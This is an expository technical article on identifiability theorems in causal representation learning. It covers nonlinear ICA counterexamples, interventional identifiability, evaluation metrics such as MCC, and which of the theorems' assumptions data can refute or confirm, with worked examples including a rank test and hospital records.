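# Untestable assumptions, misspecification and approximate identifiability in causal representation learning

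## What identifiability theorems promise and what they assume

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that starts from raw measurements, such as images or readings from cells, and tries to recover the few hidden variables that produced them and the causal relations among those variables. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of a picture of two balls in a box. The picture has many pixels, but the balls' four coordinates determine what it looks like. If the first ball influences where the second one goes, some of those coordinates are causes of others. A learning method has to recover the coordinates and the causal relations among them from the pictures alone.

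Identifiability theorems state conditions under which this is possible in principle. Anyone applying such a theorem to a real dataset needs to know exactly what its conclusion covers and which assumptions it requires.

### Latent factors, encoders and allowed ambiguities

The latent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ are hidden variables. An unknown mixing function $f$ turns them into an observation, $x = f(z)$, and a learned encoder $g$ maps the observation to a representation, $\hat z = g(x)$. Identifiability theorems concern the composition $h = g \circ f$, which maps the true factors to the learned ones. Most assume that $f$ is invertible, because no encoder could map two settings of the factors to different representations if both produced the same observation.

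A model can reproduce the data perfectly without recovering $z$. Ahuja and colleagues point out that if an encoder and decoder reconstruct every observation perfectly, inserting any invertible map $b$ after the encoder and $b^{-1}$ before the decoder keeps the reconstruction perfect but can change the representation almost arbitrarily.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if two different parameter values never give the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with coins. A coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$ is identifiable, because we can learn $\theta$ from enough flips. If a computer program instead draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" when the number is positive, the probability of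 heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ then give the same distribution of flips, so we cannot tell them apart however many flips we collect.

In representation learning the "parameter" is a pair: a mixing function $f$ and a distribution $p$ of the latent factors. Let $\mathcal M$ be the class of pairs that a theorem admits, and let $\mathcal H$ be a set of transformations that one is willing to ignore, the allowed ambiguity. Then $\mathcal M$ is identifiable up to $\mathcal H$ if, for any two pairs $(f,p)$ and $(\tilde f,\tilde p)$ in $\mathcal M$ with $z \sim p$ and $\tilde z \sim \tilde p$,

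$$f(z) \overset{d}{=} \tilde f(\tilde z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde f^{-1}\circ f \in \mathcal H,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". This is in essence the definition that Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, work with. Read $(f,p)$ as the truth and $(\tilde f,\tilde p)$ as the fitted model. The encoder is then $\tilde f^{-1}$, and the conclusion is that $\hat z = h(z)$ for some $h$ in $\mathcal H$.

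Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list three standard choices of $\mathcal H$:

- Reordering and rescaling: $h(z) = PDz$, with $P$ a permutation matrix and $D$ an invertible diagonal one. If the true factors are a temperature $T$ and a current $I$, the encoder might return $(3I, -2T)$.
- Coordinatewise nonlinear: $h(z) = (h_1(z_{\pi(1)}), \dots, h_d(z_{\pi(d)}))$, where $\pi$ is a permutation and each $h_j$ is smooth and invertible. The encoder might return $(\sinh I, \tanh T)$.
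- Affine: $h(z) = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible. The encoder might return $(T + I,\ T - 2I)$.

Each learned coordinate tracks one factor under either of the first two guarantees, but under an affine guarantee every coordinate may mix all the factors. A user with only an affine guarantee therefore can't yet meaningfully ask what an individual coordinate stands for.

### Linear mixtures: a case that works

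Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors, usually called sources and written $s$, are statistically independent. In the linear version, $x = As$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of $A$ by it leaves $x$ unchanged, as does swapping two sources along with their columns. If the model includes a constant offset, one can also shift a source and adjust the offset to compensate. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that under suitable conditions these are the only ambiguities, though Gaussian sources are the one exception.

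The density of a vector of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the vector does not change its distribution, and a rotated $A$ fits the data equally well. The standard theorem therefore allows at most one Gaussian source.

Why non-Gaussian sources escape takes only a few lines, following the proof of Hyvärinen and colleagues. Suppose a candidate solution $y = Us$ also has independent components. After rescaling everything to unit variance, $U$ must be orthogonal, so $\log p(y) = \sum_i \log p_i(s_i)$ with $s = U^\top y$. Independence of the $y_k$ means that the mixed second derivatives of $\log p(y)$ vanish, which in matrix form reads

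$$U\,\mathrm{diag}\big((\log p_i)''(s_i)\big)\,U^\top = \text{a diagonal matrix, for every } s.$$

For a non-Gaussian source, $(\log p_i)''$ varies with $s_i$, so we can pick a point $s$ at which all the diagonal entries differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of unit eigenvectors, up to order and sign, so $U$ must be a permutation with sign flips. For unit-variance Gaussians, the entries all equal $-1$ and the left side is $-UU^\top = -I$, so every orthogonal $U$ satisfies the equation.

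### Nonlinear mixtures: why independence is too weak

Let $f$ be an arbitrary smooth invertible function and the result collapses. Take $z = (z_1, z_2)$ with two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and turn each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin:

$$m(z) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta(r) & -\sin\theta(r) \\ \sin\theta(r) & \cos\theta(r) \end{pmatrix} z, \qquad r = |z|.$$

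With $\theta(r) = \pi r^2/2$, the point $(1,0)$ makes a quarter turn to $(0,1)$ and the point $(\sqrt2, 0)$ makes a half turn to $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, so the horizontal axis becomes a spiral. The overall distribution stays the same because $m$ sends $(r,\varphi)$ to $(r, \varphi + \theta(r))$ in polar coordinates, which preserves area, and the Gaussian density depends only on $r$. So $m(z)$ also has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Since $x = f(z) = (f \circ m^{-1})(m(z))$, the mixing function $f \circ m^{-1}$ with factors $m(z)$ fits the data exactly as well as $f$ with factors $z$. The two cannot be distinguished with any amount of data, and none of the three ambiguities above relates them.

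The swirl also works without Gaussian factors. Buchholz and colleagues give the same construction, which goes back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999, for factors that are uniform on a cube. The rotation angle drops to zero before the swirl reaches the boundary, so the false solution can agree with the true mixing function everywhere except inside a small ball. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains, a nonlinear function applied to each source separately can give it any marginal distribution, including a Gaussian. One can therefore convert the sources to Gaussians, rotate them, and convert them back, which mixes them thoroughly but leaves their distribution unchanged.

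A second construction, due to Darmois in the early 1950s, does not even need independent sources to begin with. It builds independent components directly from the observations. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write it as

$$y_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The first component $y_1$ is the percentile of $x_1$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, $y_2$, is the percentile of $x_2$ among observations with the same $x_1$. It is uniform whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $y_1$. Continuing in this way gives $n$ independent uniform variables from practically any data with a density. But $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, which is in general a mixture of all the true sources. Starting from $x_2$ gives different components. One can even replace $x_1$ with nearly any function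 of the observations and construct the remaining components the same way, so nearly any function can pass for an "independent component".

No single fixed distribution over the factors, however elaborate, is enough to identify a general nonlinear mixing function. This includes distributions with dependent factors, which would be a natural choice for causal work because causally related factors are dependent. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives the argument. For any distribution, some invertible map turns a random vector with that distribution into independent Gaussians. Applying the map, rotating the Gaussians, and then inverting the map changes the factors but leaves their distribution the same.

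Locatello, Bauer and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the problem in machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018, conference version 2019). A representation is disentangled, roughly, if changing one factor changes one of its coordinates. They proved that for two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps keep the distribution of $z$ and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled for one version of the factors is then entangled for the other, and no one can tell from the observations which version is real. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

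Locatello and colleagues' theorem concerns arbitrary data, and they concede that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem still shows that any success must rest on an assumption about the data that did not come from the unlabelled observations.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Researchers have found quite a few assumptions that do the job. They fall into about five kinds.

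- Restricted mixing functions. The linear case is the extreme one. Buchholz and colleagues proved that conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, also work in three or more dimensions, up to reordering, sign flips, a shift and one common rescaling. Volume preservation is too weak, and the swirl above shows why, since it preserves volume itself. For polynomial mixing, Ahuja and colleagues obtain affine recovery by counting degrees. If the true and learned decoders are both quadratic in a single factor, then $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must both be at most quadratic in $z$. A quadratic $\hat z$ would make $\hat z^2$ quartic, so $\hat z$ has to be linear.
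- Several environments. An environment is a dataset collected under one fixed set of conditions. Suppose the factors are independent given an observed label $u$, such as the environment or the class, and their distributions change with $u$. A false solution must now reproduce every one of those distributions with the same mixing function. A swirl that leaves one round Gaussian unchanged will generally distort another with unequal variances.
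- Interventions. Here an experimenter changes the mechanism that sets a factor. In the terminology of Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a hard or do-intervention fixes the factor at a constant, a perfect intervention cuts it off from its causes but may leave it random, and an imperfect one changes how it depends on its causes without removing the dependence. Hard interventions are very informative. Ahuja and colleagues require some coordinate $\hat z_k$ to be constant on the dataset in which factor $z_i$ was fixed. With polynomial mixing $\hat z_k$ is already an affine function of all the factors, and since the other factors still vary, their coefficients must be zero. That leaves $z_i$, up to shift and scale.
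- Multiple views. Two instruments may record the same latent state, each through its own mixing function. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies nonlinear ICA in this setting.
- Time. If the factors are independent time series, then $z_i(t)$ is independent of $z_j(t-\tau)$ for every lag $\tau$, which gives many more constraints than a single snapshot does. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results of this type. With enough temporal dependence and non-Gaussianity, one recovers each factor up to a monotonic function. Methods that rely on changing variances sometimes deliver less, and in the simplest models only the squares of the factors.

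### One theorem in full

Apart from those on interventions, the results so far have little to do with causes. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that the latent factors and the causal graph among them can be recovered together, without assuming a parametric form for the mixing function or the causal mechanisms.

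They start from a structural causal model, in which each factor is a function of its direct causes (its parents in the graph $G$) and its own noise variable, $z_i = F_i(z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, u_i)$, and the noise variables are independent. The joint density then splits into one mechanism per factor, $p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$. A single dataset is not enough to identify this structure, because one could always treat the independent noises $u$ as the "true" factors, fold the functions $F_i$ into the mixing function, and report a graph without arrows. The theorem rules this out with interventions, under the following assumptions.

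1. The graph has no cycles, and the only conditional independences among the factors are those that the graph implies (a condition called faithfulness).
2. The number of factors, $n$, is known.
3. The mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse on its image, and it is the same in every environment.
4. Every environment arises from the same causal model by a perfect intervention on exactly one factor.
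5. For each factor there are at least two environments with different perfect interventions on it. The analyst knows which datasets form such a pair, but need not know which factor the pair targets.
6. All densities are continuously differentiable and positive everywhere on $\mathbb R^n$.
7. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two densities that a pair of interventions gives to $z_i$, the derivative of $a_i/b_i$ is nowhere zero. Two Gaussians with the same variance and different means satisfy this.

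If an encoder and a graph $\hat G$ meet the same conditions and reproduce the distribution of the observations in every environment, then the learned factors equal the true ones up to reordering and an invertible function of each coordinate. The graph $\hat G$ is then the true graph $G$ with its nodes relabelled by the same reordering.

The proof of the first part is short enough to sketch. Write $z = \psi(\hat z)$. In a pair of environments that target $z_i$, all mechanisms except that of $z_i$ are equal, so in the ratio of the two densities everything else cancels, including the Jacobian of $\psi$. What remains is

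$$\frac{\hat a_k(\hat z_k)}{\hat b_k(\hat z_k)} = \frac{a_i(\psi_i(\hat z))}{b_i(\psi_i(\hat z))},$$

where $k$ is the coordinate that the fitted model treats as the target. Differentiate with respect to any other coordinate $\hat z_l$. The left side gives zero, condition 7 keeps the derivative of $a_i/b_i$ away from zero, and so $\partial\psi_i/\partial\hat z_l = 0$. Hence $z_i$ depends on $\hat z_k$ alone.

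The graph follows from faithfulness. Suppose $z_i$ causes $z_j$ directly but the learned graph lacks that arrow. In an environment with a perfect intervention on $z_i$, the two corresponding learned coordinates would be independent given the learned parents of the second. Since each learned coordinate is a function of one true factor, the same independence would hold between $z_i$ and $z_j$, which contradicts faithfulness.

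The scale of each recovered factor is arbitrary, so one cannot predict the numerical outcome of an intervention from the representation alone. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that an information-theoretic measure of how strongly one factor influences another is the same in every equivalent solution. They also prove a version of their identifiability theorem for two factors that needs only one intervention on each plus an unperturbed dataset, provided that the original and intervened mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other.

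### Three idealisations

Besides the listed conditions, practically every theorem of this kind shares three more assumptions, which are already in the definition and which papers seldom list.

Identifiability theorems assume that the model class $\mathcal M$ contains both the true mixing function and the true latent distribution, because the definition of identifiability compares only members of $\mathcal M$. If the truth lies even slightly outside $\mathcal M$, the guarantee no longer applies, and the definition does not limit how wrong the representation may be.

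Data are unlimited. The premise is that two distributions are equal, whereas a finite sample is compatible with many distributions.

Identifiability theorems assume exact training. Their conclusions hold for models that match the observed distribution perfectly or, for methods that minimise a loss, for models that exactly minimise its expected value. They don't cover a network whose training stopped at a good but imperfect loss.

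Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) write in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that assumptions like the first two typically hold at best approximately in real settings. Some theorems still hold under limited violations. Theirs covers mixing functions close to a local isometry (a map that preserves small distances), and a recent one by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, covers observations that are not quite conditionally independent.

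### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are both called "identifiability". A model is statistically identifiable if independent training runs produce the same representation up to the allowed ambiguity. It is structurally identifiable if the representation matches the true latent factors up to the allowed ambiguity.

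In the exact case, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two runs that both match the truth also match each other. The converse is false, since a training procedure could always settle on the same nonlinear mixture of the true factors, and every run would then agree with the others and be wrong. A 2021 theorem by Roeder and colleagues, restated by Nelson and colleagues, gives a more realistic example. With perfect optimisation on infinite data, classifiers and GPT-type language models learn the same penultimate-layer representation every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. This result is useful and assumes very little about the data, but it gives no reason to think that any direction in the layer corresponds to a variable in the world.

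### Two common scores

On simulated data, where the true factors are known, researchers usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate, pair each factor with a different coordinate so that the total correlation across pairs is as large as possible, and average the correlations of those pairs.

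$$\mathrm{MCC}(z,\hat z) = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The other frequent score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance of the true factors that a regression on the learned representation can explain.

MCC with ordinary correlations is suited to identifiability up to reordering and rescaling, while $R^2$ from a linear regression is suited to identifiability up to an affine map. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees lowers MCC to about 0.71 but leaves $R^2$ at 1. For the swirled Gaussian with $\theta(r) = \pi r^2/2$, a direct calculation gives an MCC of about 0.08 and a linear $R^2$ below 0.01, even though the model fits the data perfectly. Joshi and colleagues have catalogued ways in which both scores can mislead.

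von Kügelgen and colleagues used MCC to check their two-factor theorem. They simulated 50 different causal systems in which one factor causes the other, and fitted models with the right graph and intervention targets alongside models with a wrong graph or swapped targets. Only the correctly specified models reached an MCC close to 1. In most cases they also assigned the highest likelihood to held-out data, a comparison that does not require the true factors.

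## Sorting a theorem's assumptions into testable and untestable

An identifiability guarantee covers a dataset only if every condition of the theorem holds for it. An assessment therefore starts by listing the conditions and sorting them by whether data could refute them, confirm them, or do neither. A condition on the number of datasets can be checked by counting, but most of the other conditions concern the latent factors or the mixing function, neither of which is observed.

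### Refuting and confirming

Data can refute a condition if there is some distribution of observations that no model satisfying the condition could produce, and can confirm it if there is some distribution that only models satisfying it could produce. A condition may have one of these properties without the other. Suppose two models produce the same distribution but only one satisfies the condition. Every dataset is then equally probable under both, so no amount of data can distinguish the models or confirm the condition, though a different distribution might still have refuted it.

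Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, give an example of such a pair. Their theorem recovers causally related factors from environments in which the causal influences change. It requires that, for every factor, there is some environment in which the factor's parents have no influence on it. Suppose the true mechanism is

$$z_2 = g_u(z_1) + h(z_1) + n_2,$$

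where $g_u$ depends on the environment $u$ and vanishes in one of them, while $h$ is always the same. The condition fails, because $h$ never goes away. Now define $z_2' = z_2 - h(z_1)$, and let the mixing function add $h(z_1)$ back before it produces the observation. Every dataset stays the same, yet the new factor obeys $z_2' = g_u(z_1) + n_2$, which does satisfy the condition. An analyst who fits a model of the required form gets a perfect fit and the wrong factor. If $h(z_1) = 2z_1$ and both $z_1$ and $n_2$ have unit variance, then $z_2'$ and $z_2$ correlate at only 0.45 in the environment where $g_u$ vanishes.

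Liu and colleagues call their conditions and their generative model "inherently untestable in practice" and say this limitation is common throughout causal representation learning. That is slightly too pessimistic for the field as a whole, because data can refute several of the usual conditions, although they can confirm very few.

A test usually checks an observable consequence of several assumptions together, so a failed test shows that at least one of them is false but not which one.

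### The usual conditions

The table takes each condition with the rest of its theorem held fixed, and supposes unlimited data.

| Condition | Can data refute it? | Can data confirm it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough environments, diverse enough | Yes | No | Redundant environments show up in the observations, but the full condition concerns derivatives of the unseen latent density |
| Non-Gaussian sources (linear ICA) | Yes | Yes | ICA recovers the non-Gaussian sources, and what it leaves mixed is Gaussian |
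| Injective mixing | Only if a whole dimension disappears | No | If two latent states look the same, a model that treats them as one state fits equally well |
| Noise-free mixing | Yes, with more measurements than factors | No | Observations must lie on a surface with one dimension per factor, but noise along that surface looks like movement of the factors |
| Independent latents | With linear mixing, yes; with general mixing and one dataset, no | No | Models with dependent latents fit equally well |
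| Single-node interventions | Yes, in linear models | No | The rank test below catches some violations and misses others |
| No missing latent factor | In part | No | A missing factor that affects the observations adds a dimension, but a hidden common cause of two latents need not |
| Conditions on latent distances | Sometimes | No | Stretching the latent axes changes the distances, and a matching change in the mixing function hides it |

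The condition on environments has two halves. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow interventions on several factors at once, and in exchange they need many environments. Their minimum is

$$3n + 3E + \Delta - 2S + 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of factors, $E$ and $\Delta$ count the links and triangles in the undirected graph of dependences among the factors, and $S$ counts the factors that have no effects on others. A chain $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$ needs at least 14 environments. If $Z_1$ also affects $Z_3$ directly, the minimum rises to 18. So the number of datasets required depends on the graph that the analyst is trying to learn.

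The environments must also differ in the right way. Ng and colleagues require certain first, second and third derivatives of the latent log-density to vary across environments in linearly independent directions. Nobody can compute these without the factors, but part of the condition is visible anyway. The mixing function is the same in every environment, so its Jacobian cancels when one compares two of them:

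$$\log\frac{p^{(u)}(x)}{p^{(0)}(x)} = \log\frac{p^{(u)}(z)}{p^{(0)}(z)}, \qquad x = f(z).$$

If one of these log-ratios is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, their derivatives are linearly dependent and the condition is false.

The same cancellation makes it possible to confirm or refute one condition. von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the ratio of a factor's densities under two interventions is never flat. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, use a slightly weaker version called interventional discrepancy. Assuming the two environments differ only in that factor's mechanism, this ratio equals the ratio of the observed densities, so one can check the observed ratio for flat regions.

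Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that when all the causal variables are latent, one can always treat a hidden common cause as another latent factor by raising $n$. This assumes that one knows how many factors are needed. But with more factors, it is less plausible that the observations determine them all, as injectivity requires. For instance, a photograph of a plain ball doesn't reveal its spin, so counting spin as a latent factor would make the mixing function non-injective.

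Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place paired observations close together. Theorems about it often impose conditions on distances, for example that the probability of a pair depends only on the distance between its two sets of latent factors. If this is true when one factor is brightness, it is generally false when that factor is the logarithm of brightness, although the images are the same. Some versions of the assumption still have a testable consequence. If both members of a pair pass through the same mixing function and their joint latent density depends only on distance, swapping the members must leave the distribution of pairs unchanged.

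### Independence, good predictions and invariance

If a trained model's learned coordinates pass a test of independence, that is only weak evidence that the model is correct. Darmois's construction gives independent coordinates for practically any data, and many methods train for independence directly.

When the true factors cause one another, independence is actually a bad sign. Recovery up to reordering and coordinatewise functions preserves dependence, so a correct representation of dependent factors must have dependent coordinates. An example is the false solution that treats the noise variables as the factors. Take the chain

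$$Z_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Z_2 = Z_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Z_3 = Z_2 + \varepsilon_3,$$

where the three noises are independent standard normals. An encoder that returns $(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3)$ loses no information and has perfectly independent coordinates. Its second coordinate correlates with $Z_2$ at 0.71, and its third with $Z_3$ at 0.58.

A second environment does not necessarily help. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, compare two models with two latent factors each. In the first, $Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1$, so the factors are dependent. In the second they are independent. The mixing matrices are

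$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat G = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both models all noises have variance 1 in the first environment, and the noise of $Z_2$ has variance 1/4 in the second. Both then give the observations the covariance matrices

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & -16 \\ -16 & 13 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -7 \\ -7 & 25/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

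With Gaussian noise the two models are therefore indistinguishable.

Some researchers rely on performance instead. *Beyond DAGs* (2024), which derives identifiability results for multimodal data, concedes that its conditions generally cannot be verified directly. It argues that consistent gains on downstream tasks, such as learning from few examples, make it reasonable to infer that the conditions hold at least approximately. This is weak evidence, because a representation can contain nearly all the information about the factors without separating them. The benchmark *CausalVerse* (2025) tested several methods on simulated scenes that did not strictly meet their assumptions. Across three image-based scenes, contrastive learning averaged an $R^2$ of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.43, while a supervised baseline scored 0.99 on both. The low MCC is expected, because the contrastive method is designed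 to recover groups of factors and not single ones, but a user who checked only the predictions would not detect it.

Stable predictions across environments have the same weakness. A predictor that uses the direct causes of a target keeps working when someone intervenes on other variables, so one might hope that a representation which supports such a predictor contains the causes. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that this isn't enough, even with unlimited data and interventions that set all the latent factors to arbitrary values. Write the best predictor as $k \circ g$, where $g$ is the encoder and $k$ predicts the target from the representation. For any invertible map $\Psi$,

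$$k \circ g = (k \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ g),$$

so the scrambled encoder $\Psi \circ g$ supports exactly the same predictions. Requiring $k$ to be linear hardly helps. If the target depends only on $z_1$, one can still replace $z_2$ with $z_2^3$, or with almost anything else that keeps the map invertible.

### A rank test for single-node interventions

Many theorems assume that each environment changes the mechanism of exactly one factor. In linear models, this assumption has a consequence that we can check without knowing the factors. We can use the chain above to show how the check works and where it fails.

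Solve each equation of the chain for its noise and divide by the noise's standard deviation. The coefficients form one vector per factor: $(1,0,0)$, $(-1,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,1)$. The inverse covariance matrix of the factors is the sum of the outer products of these vectors with themselves,

$$K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A single-node intervention replaces one vector $v$ with another vector $w$, so it changes $K_0$ by $ww^\top - vv^\top$, which has rank at most 2, with at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Squires and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the observations. If $x = Gz$ and $H$ is the (pseudo)inverse of $G$, the inverse covariance of $x$ is $H^\top K H$. $H$ doesn't change the rank of the difference or the signs of its nonzero eigenvalues, so the analyst can check these properties without knowing $G$.

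Suppose first that an intervention cuts $Z_3$ from $Z_2$ and leaves it with unit-variance noise. The vector $(0,-1,1)$ becomes $(0,0,1)$, and

$$K_1 - K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This has rank 2 and eigenvalues 0.62 and −1.62, as it should. If the intervention also halves the variance of $Z_1$, then

$$K_2 - K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

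which has rank 3. No single-node intervention could produce this, so the data refute the assumption.

Now leave all the arrows alone and halve only the noise variances of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The difference is

$$K_3 - K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It has rank 2, so the rank test passes although the intervention changed two factors. The eigenvalues still expose the violation, because 2.62 and 0.38 are both positive. But if the two variances move in opposite directions, that check fails as well. With the variance of $Z_1$ at 1/2 and the noise variance of $Z_2$ at 3/2,

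$$K_4 - K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & -1/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.77 and −0.43.

If the noise is Gaussian, no test on these two datasets can show that the single-node assumption is false. Define the false factors $P = 2Z_1 - Z_2$ and $Q = 2Z_1 + Z_2$. In the unperturbed data, $P$ has variance 2, and $Q$ equals $P$ plus independent noise of variance 8. In the perturbed data, $P$ still has variance 2, but $Q$ has variance 6 and is independent of $P$. The third factor is $Z_3 = (Q-P)/2 + \varepsilon_3$ in both datasets. A model with factors $P$, $Q$ and $Z_3$ can therefore treat the perturbation as a perfect intervention on $Q$ alone. This model satisfies the single-node assumption and fits the data as well as the true model, which violates it.

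The false model needs $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$ to be independent of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. With equal variances these are always uncorrelated, but they are independent only if the noises are Gaussian. If the noises are non-Gaussian, statistics beyond the covariance could therefore reveal that the model is false. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) uses such statistics and finds the target of a single-node intervention from a matrix difference of rank 1.

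One has to estimate the covariances, and sampling error gives nearly every estimated difference full rank. Squires and colleagues describe a hypothesis test for implications of the single-node assumption and report that it works well empirically. But even a perfect covariance test would accept $K_4$.

### Refutable but not identifiable: hospital records

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) sorts assumptions into testable and untestable for representations learned from electronic health records. A patient's record contains a laboratory value only if a clinician ordered the test, so the record reflects both the patient's physiology and the hospital's habits. Researchers sometimes compare hospitals to separate the two, assuming that biology is the same everywhere but practice varies. The hypothesis of interest, biological invariance, is that patients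 in the same physiological state have the same outcome probabilities at every hospital.

Their paper has a table that asks of each assumption whether observational data can check it. The answer is a plain no for biological invariance itself and for two auxiliary assumptions:

- Exclusion: once physiology and hospital are fixed, neither the ordering of a test nor the representation has any further bearing on the outcome.
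- Representation sufficiency: patients with the same representation have the same distribution of physiological states at every hospital.

Data cannot check that the representation loses information about physiology either, though any finite-dimensional summary of a richer state does. Data can partly check that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it. If the representation depends on physiology in the same way at every hospital, differences in the representations between hospitals imply that the hospitals have different mixes of patients. The last assumption, that a laboratory value is undefined when nobody ran the test, is true by definition.

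If biological invariance, exclusion and representation sufficiency all hold, patients with the same representation must have the same outcome probabilities at every hospital. This prediction is testable because it concerns observed quantities. Shahin and colleagues summarise the position as "Falsifiability does not imply identifiability", meaning that data can refute the three assumptions jointly but can't establish whether biological invariance is true.

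Their worked example has two hospitals, where 30% and 70% of patients have sepsis. The representation is a warning flag that is wrong 10% of the time. Mortality is 80% with sepsis and 20% without at both hospitals, so biological invariance holds. Yet mortality among flagged patients is 67.6% at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, because more of the flagged patients at the second really have sepsis. In a rival model, the flag is the true physiological state and the hospitals give different care. This model produces exactly the same joint distribution of flags, outcomes and hospitals. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the gap with 80% power, but more patients would only measure it more precisely and could not show which model is correct.

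A passed test is also inconclusive. Shahin and colleagues construct models in which the hospitals do differ, but the differences cancel among patients with the same representation. They point out that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence, which is a reason to doubt such models, but this reason rests on a judgement about which models are typical, not on the data. Without the auxiliary assumptions, no data could refute biological invariance, because one can always posit a latent state that already includes the outcome.

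### Choices for an untestable condition

Sometimes the best response to an unverifiable assumption is to use a different theorem, one that requires more data instead. Varıcı and colleagues consider faithfulness (no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies) hard to verify, and they show that it is unnecessary if the analyst has an unperturbed dataset in addition to two perfect interventions per factor.

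Domain knowledge can support a condition about how the data were produced. Liu and colleagues require that a causal influence vanish in some environment, and defend this by citing gene knock-outs and drugs that completely block a protein interaction. Ng and colleagues cite RNA interference as an intervention that changes a mechanism without removing the influence of its causes. A biologist who knows which technique the laboratory used can therefore judge whether it is reasonable to call the intervention perfect. The assumption that each intervention targets a single node needs separate support. Squires and colleagues do not expect every small molecule to affect just one cellular mechanism, and suggest keeping only the selective ones.

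Experimental control goes further because it can make a condition true by design. If the hospitals in the example ran an exact test for sepsis on every patient, they could compare mortality among patients with sepsis directly. Shahin and colleagues prove that two imperfect tests also suffice when physiology has two states, the hospitals have different patient mixes, each test is equally accurate at both hospitals, and the tests' errors are independent of each other and of the outcome. These are still assumptions, but they mostly concern laboratory assays, which people know a good deal about. Randomised changes in ordering practice would also provide information that passive records lack.

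Even experiments cannot test every assumption. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a randomised trial can refute the absence of an arrow in a causal graph, but no experiment can refute assumptions about what would have happened to the same individual under another treatment. Experimenters may also lack the necessary control. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) observes that pairs of observations that share some latent factors are hard to acquire, because producing them requires direct control over the latent representation. Even an experimenter who can intervene on a single factor may be unable to cut it off from its causes.

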